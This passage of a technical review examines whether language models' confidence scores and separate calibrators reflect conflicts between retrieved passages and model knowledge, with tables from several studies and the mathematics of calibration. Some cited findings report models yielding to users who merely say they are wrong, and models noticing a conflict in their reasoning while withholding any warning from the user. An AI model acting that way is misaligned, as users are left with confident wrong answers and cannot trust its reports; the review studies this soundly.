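The larger problem is that the table shows how often confidence falls but not by how much. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 on every question. If it drops to 0.3 on half of them and rises to 0.91 on the others, the mean change is −0.295, a strong response. If it drops to 0.89 on half and rises to 0.99 on the others, the mean change is +0.04. The table would show 50% in both cases. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that contradictions affect confidence "only marginally", but the table cannot support that claim because it doesn't report the size of the changes.

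Because the filter kept only questions that started with a correct answer, the drop in accuracy shows roughly how much confidence should have fallen. With half the passages changed, the reader was right on 52% of the Natural Questions, a fall of 48 points. A score that follows accuracy should have fallen by a similar amount on average. Falls on half the questions could produce that average if they were very large, but nothing in the table suggests that they were. Han and colleagues later measured the size of the change directly and found that adding a wrong document to a right one reduced the average margin between the two possible answers in all six of their models.

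The filter also biases the count. Questions that the reader gets right tend to start with high confidence, and a score of 0.98 has much more room to fall than to rise. Even an edit that changed confidence at random could therefore lower it more often than it raised it. Some of the 62–74% on TriviaQA, and some of the 64–74% that Longpre and colleagues found, may not be a response to conflict.

A harmless edit would provide a baseline. Longpre and colleagues also made such edits, replacing answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". These edits create no conflict, but the model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. If confidence also fell on, say, 60% of questions after such an edit, then a fall on 62% after a real conflict would be very weak evidence that confidence responds to conflict.

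For the same reason, the table does not show that the calibrator is better. Chen and colleagues say it outperforms generation probability because its score fell more often in every row. But by that measure, a score that fell on every question would rank highest, even though the reader still had the right answer on about half of them. A fair comparison would test whether the scores fell more on the questions where the reader switched to a wrong answer.

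### Edits that remove the support for an answer

Chen and colleagues also edited passages to remove support for the original answer without suggesting another. They used a parser to find the main verb of each sentence containing the answer, then negated it, added "might" or "may", or put it in the future tense. In a fourth version, a language model filled in a new verb. The table uses their sentence about the 1995 Bills, who won the AFC East. Its third column covers questions for which they edited every sentence containing the answer.

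| Edit | Sentence after the edit | Original answer kept | Generation probability fell | Calibrator's score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The 1995 Bills did not win | 71% | 66% | 70% |
| Modality | The 1995 Bills might win | 84% | 63% | 66% |
| Future tense | The 1995 Bills will win | 87% | 59% | 63% |
| Infilling | The 1995 Bills lost | 85% | 61% | 64% |

Chen and colleagues expected the reader to drop the original answer, but it mostly did not. This is good evidence that the reader picks a name or date of the right type with little regard to what the sentence claims about it. The evidence is limited, however, because the edits covered every relevant sentence for only about 15% of the questions, presumably those with few mentions of the answer, and because the reader had been trained always to give an answer. If no passage names another year, 1995 may still be the best guess,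 particularly when the sentence only says that the Bills "might" win. A reader that took the edits into account could give the same answer with much less confidence, so the confidence scores are more informative here than the answers.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the calibrator's score decreased. The figure is only 30–40% of the questions in the main text but 63–70% in an appendix table, the source of the last two columns above. The two ranges add up to about 100%, so the main text probably gives the share of questions on which the score did not decrease.

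Two other details support the appendix. The main text describes the reader as least sensitive to the future tense, which has the lowest percentage in the appendix. If those percentages counted scores that did not fall, the future tense would be the edit with the strongest effect. The appendix also plots the ratio of the calibrator's score after the edit to its score before. The distribution is bell-shaped and leans slightly towards lower scores, which fits a fall on more than half the questions.

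With this correction, the result is less alarming than it sounds in the main text, because the calibrator usually responds in the right direction. The plot still supports the claim that scores stay "mostly steady", since the changes it shows are centred near zero. It is the study's only evidence of how far scores moved, and it covers the calibrator after these edits, not generation probability after a substitution.

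### Whether the conflicts were believable

Because entity substitution picks the new answer at random, the result can be absurd. When a question asked whom the Lions, a football team, played on Thanksgiving, the procedure chose "Heartbreak Hotel". Longpre and colleagues graded their own substitutions and found the replacement grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the originals. They could find the intended answer in 82% of the substituted passages and 91% of the originals. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a newer dataset built by substitution, lists similar problems among its limitations, including foreign cities placed in Illinois, and pronouns and abbreviations that still refer to the original name.

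An absurd substitute answer is weak evidence, so a reader model may be right to stay confident in the original answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a passage in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and it still answered Washington, D.C. Models often didn't adopt the false answer from edited passages like this one, but they usually did when the researchers had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it.

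That finding concerns passages that all support the same answer. When Xie and colleagues gave models one coherent passage for each answer, the memorization ratio on a set of factual questions was 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. The Fusion-in-Decoder reader's ratio was 68% on Natural Questions when half its passages were changed, so clumsy edits alone do not explain a preference for the familiar answer.

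Chen and colleagues also ran a check in which they replaced the random substitutes with answers from the AmbigQA dataset that are correct under another reading of the question. They report in the main text that this weakened the preference for the original answer, but in the appendix that it strengthened it. On matched questions, the results hardly differed. With half the passages changed, the reader kept the original answer in 52% of cases with random substitutes and 51% with valid ones, so implausible names probably did not distort the answers much. But the check did not cover how often generation probability fell, so believable conflicts might have lowered confidence more.

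Real search results also differ from edited ones in other ways. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues collected web passages about claims that fact-checkers had examined. About half the passages took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim. The passages also conflicted with the model's parametric knowledge less often than those in two popular artificial datasets. Chen and colleagues used more realistic passages than those datasets did, because they took passages a retriever had found and changed only the answer, but an even split between two definite answers is still unusual in real search results.

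It is also unclear how the findings would change with a larger model. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. By contrast, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that models given a real document that contradicted their parametric knowledge rarely kept their old answer, and that larger models may have been less biased towards it. Chen and colleagues warned that their results on memorization would not hold for models with much richer parametric knowledge.

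## Whether the scores of later models respond to conflict

Chen and colleagues counted only how often confidence fell after a conflict. Later studies used newer models and several kinds of score, and also measured how far confidence fell, so the size of the fall can be compared with the fall in accuracy.

### Entropy and agreement between samples

Soudani and colleagues asked Llama2-chat and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters each, questions from three datasets, with and without documents. They sampled ten answers per question and computed seven uncertainty scores. The table shows two of these scores, predictive entropy and EigV, on PopQA, a dataset of simple questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. EigV is roughly a count of the different meanings among the ten answers.

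| Document in the prompt | Llama2-chat: entropy | Llama2-chat: meanings | Mistral: entropy | Mistral: meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 4.25 | 1.51 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant, chosen by hand | 1.11 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Found by a keyword search | 0.54 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Relevant, chosen by hand | 0.34 | 1.17 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Every kind of document lowered uncertainty, even one unrelated to the question. Mistral's ten answers had about one distinct meaning with an irrelevant document, as few as with a relevant one. Some of this may be harmless, since a model that replies ten times that the document does not mention the subject would also score close to 1. But a system that uses only the score would treat those replies as a confident answer.

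Where the irrelevant document left Llama2-chat's answer unchanged, its entropy rose from 0.897 to 0.909 on PopQA and from 0.872 to 1.155 on TriviaQA. The overall fall on PopQA must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. On those, the model replaced its own unstable answer with a more stable one.

Soudani and colleagues also checked their axioms. Two of them require uncertainty to rise, one when the model keeps an answer that the document contradicts and the other when it abandons a supported answer for a contradicted one. On average, uncertainty fell in both cases. With documents from the keyword search, Llama2-chat's semantic entropy on PopQA fell from 4.16 to 3.55 in the first case and from 4.15 to 3.55 in the second. Predictive entropy also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

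They also report, for a different retriever, how many individual questions met the requirement. Among questions where the model should have become less certain of an answer it kept, predictive entropy rose on 42–48%, depending on the dataset, which is about what random movement would produce. The number of meanings rose on only 7–24%.

The main version of the test does not check whether the document contradicts the model's answer. It puts a question in the first case if the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the document. A retrieved page may not address that answer, or may even repeat the mistake, and then there is no reason to expect uncertainty to rise. The hand-picked relevant documents come closer to a real contradiction. With these, all seven scores still fell on average, but none of the falls was significant. A second version of the test, in which a classifier judged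 whether the document contradicted the answer, gave similar results to the first. There is therefore good evidence that these scores do not rise as they should, but weaker evidence that a contradiction lowers them.

### Token probabilities with one or two web pages

Han and colleagues ran the most direct test of conflict between passages. They used HealthContradict, a benchmark of 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supports the accepted answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered every question under five conditions. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, counting only "yes" and "no", so it could not be lower than 0.5. The table gives averages over the six models.

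| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.151 | 0.67 |
| Correct page | 92% | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| Wrong page | 43% | 0.456 | 0.48 |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 83% | 0.084 | 0.75 |
| Wrong page, then correct page | 71% | 0.168 | 0.65 |

When the models had only the wrong page, their confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Answering only the quarter of questions on which they were most confident would have lowered their accuracy by 2.1 points compared with answering all of them.

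The prompt may explain part of this. It told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that answered "no" after reading a page denying the accepted answer was following instructions. Its high confidence may mean only that the page was clear. Such instructions have a large effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models followed a contradicting document almost every time when told to rely on it, but only 6–71% of the time when told to rely on their own knowledge. The ECE of 0.456 would therefore probably have been lower if the prompt had asked for the true answer. This objection applies less to the two conditions with both pages, where the instruction does not determine which answer to give.

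When a wrong page was added to a correct one, mean confidence fell by 0.048 if the correct page came first and by 0.060 if it came second. When a correct page was added to a wrong one, mean confidence changed by +0.006 and −0.006 for the same two orders. Han and colleagues call this an asymmetry and conclude that uncertainty often depends on which page dominates the answer.

The four figures also imply that mean confidence was 0.054 lower with the wrong page alone than with the correct page alone. The models therefore had nearly the same average confidence on every input that contained the wrong page, whether or not the correct page was there, although accuracy on those inputs ranged from 43% to 83%.

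This suggests that the asymmetry arose because the wrong page alone already conflicted with what the models had learned. They answered 82% of the questions correctly without any page, so the wrong page usually contradicted them. Adding the correct page replaced that conflict with another, so it is not very surprising that confidence barely changed. This was still a mistake, because accuracy rose by 29 to 40 points, and confidence should have risen too or been much lower to begin with. The mixed conditions look well calibrated because accuracy rose to the level of the nearly unchanged confidence scores. ECE fell from 0.456 to 0.084 when the correct page joined the wrong one in first position.

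### The same two pages in a different order

Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct page first, by 11 points on average, though Qwen3.5-9B's gap was only 2 points and could be chance. Mean confidence differed by just 0.011 between the two orders, so the confidence scores gave almost no sign that one order was so much worse.

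The cholesterol question from the beginning is an extreme example of this. Han and colleagues report that the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was between 0.997 and 1.000 in every condition, so the table converts their figures to odds, which show the differences better.

| Pages in the prompt | Answer to "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" | Odds the model gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
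| None | Yes | 17 million to 1 |
| Correct page | Yes | 370 to 1 |
| Wrong page | No | 1 trillion to 1 |
| Correct page, then wrong page | Yes | 13,000 to 1 |
| Wrong page, then correct page | No | 1.2 million to 1 |

The model was practically certain of "yes" with the pages in one order and of "no" with them in the other. Adding the wrong page after the correct one raised the odds of "yes" from 370 to 13,000. The pages hardly justify such certainty. The supposedly correct page says that exercise can raise HDL cholesterol, the protective kind, and reduce triglycerides, a different blood fat. The supposedly wrong page denies only a direct effect on cholesterol.

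### Large differences between models

The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. The next table shows how many points of accuracy and of mean confidence each model lost when the wrong page was added alongside the correct one.

| Model | Correct page first: accuracy | Correct page first: confidence | Wrong page first: accuracy | Wrong page first: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
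| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.3 | −5.9 | −21.3 | −6.2 |
| Meditron3-8B | −11.9 | −7.8 | −19.1 | −9.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −7.3 | −3.5 | −26.7 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −8.3 | −0.5 | −22.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.1 | −0.8 | −19.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −10.9 | −10.4 | −13.0 | −10.7 |
| Mean | −9.1 | −4.8 | −20.2 | −6.0 |

On average, confidence fell by about half as much as accuracy when the correct page came first, and by less than a third as much when the wrong page came first. Every model's scores therefore responded to the conflict in the right direction, but usually by too little.

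Qwen3.5-9B is an exception. Its confidence fell almost exactly as much as its accuracy when the correct page came first, and nearly as much in the other order. Its ECE was 0.021 and 0.035 in the two conditions, and its AUROC was about 0.8 in both, so the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. This is the clearest case of an unmodified model's token probabilities responding well to conflict. Changes in training are a more likely cause than size, because Phi-4 is larger but was among the worst with the wrong page first, and Qwen3-8B, an older model of nearly the same size from the same developer, barely responded at all. However, one model is too few to establish a trend.

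Even Qwen3.5-9B did poorly when it had only the wrong page, answering 37% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.435. It had answered 87% correctly without documents, so it must often have given up a right answer, and its confidence did not fall nearly enough to match its lower accuracy. A model can therefore respond well when passages disagree with each other but badly when a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

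### One misleading passage

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) looked more closely at this second kind of conflict. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without context, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one.

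Ordinary probabilities depend only on the differences between a model's token scores, not on how high the scores are. Zhou and colleagues treat the raw scores as amounts of evidence instead. For the $K$ highest token scores $a_1,\dots,a_K$, they define epistemic uncertainty as

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)},$$

which falls as the total evidence grows.

In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden when asked for the president of the United States. Given a sentence saying that a fictitious "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it names Oliver Trump instead. The five token scores shown for the first answer add up to 107 and those for the second to 145, so the formula gives a lower uncertainty for Oliver Trump (0.033) than for Joe Biden (0.045).

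The same thing happened across the dataset. Zhou and colleagues selected the questions that a model mostly got right without context and mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. In all three models, the uncertainty scores for the wrong answers were less spread out and concentrated at lower values than those for the right answers given without context. The shift was largest for Gemma3-12B and modest for Fanar1-9b.

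Two design choices make this result look worse than it might otherwise. First, the comparison includes only questions where the misleading passage changed the answer. It leaves out those where the model kept its original answer, and uncertainty may well have risen in some of them. Second, the figures describe the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each response, so they are likely to miss the one or two tokens where a conflict over a name would show. Still, the selected questions matter most to a user, because retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one.

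### Stated confidence in small models

A model that writes down its confidence could in principle account explicitly for conflicting evidence. To test whether models do this, Liu and colleagues gave two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason step by step, either a single correct passage or the same passage with two others. The added passages were counterfactual (supporting a wrong answer), on topic but uninformative, or irrelevant.

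Average stated confidence stayed about the same when the added passages were counterfactual, but rose when the passages were uninformative or irrelevant. AUROC fell by 9% and 16% with counterfactual passages, so the scores also became worse at identifying wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues report that counterfactual passages increased ECE by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. This could mean that ECE rose by about a third of its original value or by about a third of the whole scale, which would be much worse. The paper uses percentages both ways elsewhere: an ECE improvement of "10.9%" is a difference of 0.109, while another of "39.0%" is relative to the starting value. A drop in accuracy with no change in confidence is enough to produce either increase.

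The test was also hard. The two counterfactual passages outnumbered the correct one, and if both gave the same wrong answer, a reader without other information would have had some reason to believe them. Ordinary search results from Wikipedia improved the calibration of stated confidence in all four models that Liu and colleagues tested, lowering each model's average ECE compared with using no documents. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.538 to 0.455. That is still very poor calibration, but conflicting passages accounted for only part of the problem.

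### Stated confidence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Kim and colleagues tested two proprietary models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on science questions (SciQ), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and math word problems (GSM8K). They started with correct evidence for each question (a worked solution for the word problems). To create contradicting evidence, they replaced every sentence with one that conflicted with it. To create mixed evidence, they kept all the correct sentences and added half as many conflicting ones. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy and mean stated confidence, in per cent.

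| Evidence | SciQ: accuracy | SciQ: confidence | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 24.0 | 92.4 |
| Correct | 91.5 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 99.1 |
| Mixed | 90.5 | 97.7 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| Contradicting only | 67.5 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 16.5 | 88.3 |

Mixed evidence made the models more confident than no evidence did, and almost as confident as correct evidence did. Kim and colleagues count this against the models, because it means the models treated contradictory evidence like the original, uncontradicted text. But accuracy was also almost as high as with correct evidence. GPT-4o found the right answer despite the conflicting sentences, so it had good reason to stay confident. Adding those sentences to the correct ones lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point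 and its confidence by 0.7 to 3.4 points, so if anything its confidence fell slightly too much.

GPT-3.5 did worse on the word problems, where conflicting steps reduced its accuracy from 95% to 78% but its confidence only from 99.8% to 94.9%.

With contradicting evidence alone, GPT-4o did better than the tests on smaller models would suggest. Compared with no evidence, its accuracy fell by 5.5 to 8 points and its stated confidence by 4 to 5 points. The change in confidence was roughly the right size, but the level was often badly wrong. On the word problems, its confidence was 88% while 17% of its answers were correct. The two error terms in the theorem from Li and colleagues separate these results, since the score responded to the evidence but was poorly matched to the difficulty of the questions. GPT-3.5 got both the change and the level wrong. Contradicting evidence on the word problems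 raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

Kim and colleagues also measured token probabilities and agreement between samples, which did not show the same response. Under contradicting evidence, GPT-4o's mean token probability rose by 3 points on the science questions and 2 on the word problems, while accuracy fell by almost 6 points on each. Agreement between samples stayed the same on the science questions and rose by 2 points on the word problems. The token probability figures may be unreliable, since several of the ECE values printed with them are too large to have come from the same scores. Small differences are also uncertain because GPT-4o was tested on 200 questions per dataset. Still, whether GPT-4o appears to respond to conflict depends on which score the experimenters chose.

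Stated confidence, unlike token probability, also responded to the quality of a source. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came with signs of reliability, such as a reputable source or a controlled experiment. But their accuracy did not consistently improve, and it was sometimes lower with evidence from reputable sources than with evidence from anonymous posts.

### Self-rated confidence and fame

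*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) extended the test of stated confidence to six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Two of the six were tested with reasoning switched on and off. Each model received documents containing false answers to 200 questions from PopQA, half about the most famous entities in the dataset and half about the most obscure. The models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave a final answer.

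Confidence was higher for famous entities than for obscure ones, but it did not rise steadily with fame. Among the obscure entities, the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page had no relation to confidence (a correlation of −0.005). Confidence was weakly correlated with whether the model had known the fact before it saw the document (0.134), which explains about 2% of the variation. Over all questions, the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini correlated more strongly with an entity's fame than with what the model knew about it, while Claude's correlated equally with both.

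Another result in the same study is more encouraging, although Jeripity Venkata presents it as a finding about decisions. Models that adopted the document's answer for an obscure entity had a mean confidence of 3.0 out of 5, while those that kept the correct answer had a mean of 4.4. The document was always wrong, so the ratings did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For obscure entities, excluding prompts that told the model to answer purely from the document, the correlation between low confidence and adopting the false answer was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude.

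Across all conditions, the correlation was much weaker, about 0.2 for most models and zero for Claude. Jeripity Venkata attributes Claude's result to a reversal when the model is told to rely on its own knowledge. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the strong correlation, which comes from data that include that condition. The document-only prompts are a likelier explanation. These prompts required the models to adopt the false answer, which they did 98% of the time, and the ratings reflected the models' confidence in what the document said.

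Individual ratings could still be uninformative. One question was about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Claude at least partly accepted this claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. Both times, it rated its confidence 4 and listed the same facts about comets and guitar lessons in its reasoning.

In this study, the models never rated their confidence without a document, so we cannot tell how much a conflict changed it. Another limitation is that the main analysis excludes answers that matched neither the document nor the truth, which made up 22–51% of the answers about obscure entities in the main conflict condition. These answers had a mean confidence of 3.7, between the means of the other two groups, which is consistent with many of them being attempts to hedge.

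### Why the scores often follow the winning passage

Most of these results for token probabilities and samples fit the toy reader, whose confidence fell far only when neither passage dominated. This explains why the certainty in the cholesterol example stayed the same when changing the order of the pages changed which one dominated. It also explains why Zhou and colleagues found low uncertainty on questions where the misleading passage already dominated. If the models don't strongly favor an answer before reading, as with many PopQA questions, almost any document makes one answer dominate, which would explain the falling entropy that Soudani and colleagues found.

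The explanation is incomplete. If only the winning page mattered, confidence with both pages should be close to confidence with the winning page alone. But Qwen3.5-9B lost more than ten points of confidence when given a wrong page alongside a correct one, so it must have been undecided more often or less sure of its choice. Stated confidence does not have to behave this way, because a model can write a low number next to an answer it was certain to give. GPT-4o seems to have done something like this when contradicting evidence lowered its stated confidence but not its token probability.

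The 2022 conclusion therefore needs correcting. Contradictory passages do affect confidence, and in some models by about the right amount. More often the effect is too small, particularly when the model chooses the wrong side, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the measurements so far come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of larger and proprietary models as a limitation. Frontier models are better calibrated on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that, within the same generation, the larger model had a lower (better) Brier score in every family it tested. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse at the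 high one, at 0.121.

A model can have informative confidence scores on ordinary questions and still give way when a user contradicts it without offering evidence. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to state higher confidence for correct answers than for incorrect ones, yet Claude was extremely prone to change its answer when the user simply told it that it was wrong. This conflict was with a user rather than with a document.

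In the only comparison that isolates hidden reasoning, Jeripity Venkata ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without it. The link between the models' confidence ratings and their answers was practically the same either way. All versions wrote out some reasoning in their answers because the prompt asked for it, so the comparison shows only that extra hidden reasoning did not help.

The latest tests on frontier models mostly check whether a model mentions the conflict. This differs from a confidence score but serves a similar purpose for the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model. They selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer. They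 also used two older sets of conflicts. When the models had to choose an answer and justify it briefly, only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. On most of the datasets, the models adopted the document's wrong answer more than half the time.

Models that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Answers without a warning were more often wrong, which should worry users. The psychology questions misled the models most and produced the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, so they sometimes identified a conflict without warning the user about it.

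*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as web search. Conflicts greatly reduced accuracy. For example, an agent running on GPT-5 answered 58% of factual questions correctly when its two passages agreed, and 3% when they contradicted each other. Some of the more accurate agents recognised a conflict partway through a task and then gave a wrong final answer without any sign of doubt. In many cases, agents admitted uncertainty more frequently when instructed to express it, but their accuracy fell.

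None of these studies measures how far a frontier model's stated confidence changes when someone adds a contradicting passage to an otherwise identical prompt, so that question remains open. The numbers from small models are a poor guide to the answer. Even among the six models Han and colleagues tested, the response ranged from almost nothing to almost exactly right, so the average of five points is little help in predicting how another model would respond.

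Han and colleagues' scores also differ from those a reasoning model would normally produce, because the team switched off the reasoning mode of two models to make the first token the answer. A model that reasons first may resolve the conflict in its reasoning, and the probability of its final answer then depends on text that already favors one side. This could make token probabilities even less informative, unless one also samples the reasoning several times.

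A poor response to a single convincing but false document is the weakness most likely to carry over to newer models. Every small model tested by Zhou and colleagues and by Han and colleagues had it. The frontier models Luo and colleagues studied also adopted false answers to questions they could otherwise answer, usually without a warning. Disagreement between passages may be less of a problem for newer models. GPT-4o handled mixed evidence well, and even a small model's probabilities can fall by about the right amount, as Qwen3.5-9B's did.

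## How a separate calibrator predicts correctness

If a model's own scores respond too little to conflicting evidence, a separate calibrator may predict correctness better. It only has to learn how right and wrong answers differ in the features it can observe, so it doesn't need to know the answer to a question.

### From labelled answers to a decision

The procedure is much the same in every study:

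1. Run the answering model on many questions with known answers, using the kind of input it will have in practice, retrieved passages included.
2. For each answer, record a list of numbers $z$, called features, such as the generation probability or the hidden state at some layer.
3. Label the answer $y=1$ if it is right and $y=0$ if it is wrong.
4. Fit a classifier that turns $z$ into an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability that $y=1$.
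5. Choose a threshold $\tau$ on questions that played no part in the fitting.
6. For each new question, compute $\hat p$, then answer if it exceeds $\tau$ and abstain otherwise.

Logistic regression is the simplest common classifier. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}.$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average penalty over all answers, where the penalty is $-\ln\hat p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-\hat p)$ for a wrong one. The expected penalty is lowest when $\hat p$ equals the true chance of success, so the estimates tend to be well calibrated on data like the training data.

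A calibrator learns to predict the labels it is trained on, even when they are wrong, so the labels need some care. A grader that compares strings may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4o to compare trivia answers with all the accepted variants. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) studied tool calls, which are commands a model writes for other software to execute, and accepted only exact matches.

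If $\hat p$ is calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs of mistakes, as it did under the scoring rule from Pham Van and Tran. Subramani and colleagues let the penalty vary. If a wrong call costs $c$ points and a correct one earns 1, the system should act when

$$\hat p>\tau=\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A penalty of nine points, for example, requires a confidence of 0.9. If $\hat p$ is not calibrated, this formula gives the wrong threshold. It is then safer to try several thresholds on the held-out questions and keep the one that gives the most points.

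### Why rescaling the original score is not enough

The cheapest calibrators use a single feature, the original score $s$. Temperature scaling of that score, for example, divides its log-odds by a number $T$ fitted on labelled answers:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p=\frac{\operatorname{logit}s}{T}.$$

In the earlier example, a model's score stays at 0.9 when a conflict lowers its accuracy from 90% to 60%. If half the questions involve a conflict, the overall accuracy is 75%. Temperature scaling with $T=2$ restores calibration by lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.75, but it gives that same score to questions with and without a conflict.

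No other choice of $T$ or more flexible function $g$ would help, because if $s_{\text{clean}}=s_{\text{conflict}}$, then $g(s_{\text{clean}})=g(s_{\text{conflict}})$. A function that always increases with the score also keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

The loss from ignoring other features can be calculated. Among all estimates based on $s$ alone, the one with the lowest Brier score is the average success rate at that score, $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s]$. With further features $z$ the best estimate is $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,z]$. Its error is uncorrelated with every function of $s$ and $z$, so the cross term vanishes when one expands the square, and

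$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathbb{E}[y\mid s])^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,z])^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,z]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid s])^2\bigr].$$

The right side is never negative, and it is positive whenever $z$ separates cases that have the same score but different chances of success. In the example, a feature that reveals the conflict moves each estimate by 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.9 or 0.6, and improves the Brier score by $0.15^2=0.0225$.

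The extra feature can come from the model's output probabilities instead of from inside the model. For example, many implementations of temperature scaling rescale the scores of all tokens, so they also use the probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose two answers each have probability 0.5, but one has a single alternative at 0.5 and the other has fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. With $T=2$, the first stays at 0.5 and the second falls to 0.12. A calibrator that uses only the output probabilities still can't detect a conflict that hasn't affected them.

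The tests by Subramani and colleagues show the same limit in practice. One of their baselines sorts generation probabilities into 25 bins and returns each bin's training accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced a smoothed version of ECE from 0.184 to 0.041. Their own calibrator, which adds features from the intermediate layers, reduced it to about the same level, 0.040. But with a one-point penalty for a wrong call, their calibrator scored 0.100 points per call, compared with 0.033 for the bins. With a nine-point penalty, it scored 0.024 and the bins scored 0.000, the same as a system that never acts. Using the raw probability would have lost 0.323 points per call.

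### The 2022 calibrator and its predecessors

Chen and colleagues based their calibrator on one from *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), which added information about the question and the evidence to the model's confidence. The 2022 calibrator used two features, the generation probability and the average of the encoder's vectors across the input.

The classifier was XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sends each example through a series of yes/no tests on its features and ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and fits each new tree $h_m$ to the errors that the sum of the earlier ones still makes:

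$$F_m(z)=F_{m-1}(z)+0.5\,h_m(z),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F_{100}(z)}}.$$

The factor 0.5 is the learning rate, and training ran for 100 rounds. Each tree used a random half of the training examples. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues set aside 4,000 training questions for validation and fitted the trees on the rest, nearly 80,000 for Natural Questions. They chose the settings with the highest AUROC on the validation questions, so they selected for good ranking rather than accurate probabilities.

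They also applied a sampling ratio of one half to every tree, level and split. These are probably XGBoost's feature-sampling ratios, which multiply together. If so, XGBoost considered only an eighth of the features at each split, which usually excluded the generation probability, the only feature with an obvious link to correctness.

The features were not well suited to detecting conflicts either. The reader compares passages only in its decoder, and the only decoder feature was the generation probability. Averaging the encoder's vectors also dilutes any change. A hundred passages of up to 250 tokens produce up to 25,000 vectors, but changing a two-token year once in each of eight passages replaces only 16 tokens. The surrounding vectors also change, because each vector depends on its context, but the conflict is still a small part of the average.

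On unedited questions from Natural Questions, the calibrator decided correctly whether to answer or abstain 62.9% of the time. Using generation probability alone gave 66.3%, so the calibrator did worse than one of its own inputs. Chen and colleagues suspect that the calibrator's training questions were too easy. The answering model got 52% of the test questions right but 80% of the training questions, presumably because it had been trained on those too. A calibrator should therefore be trained on questions that the answering model has not seen.

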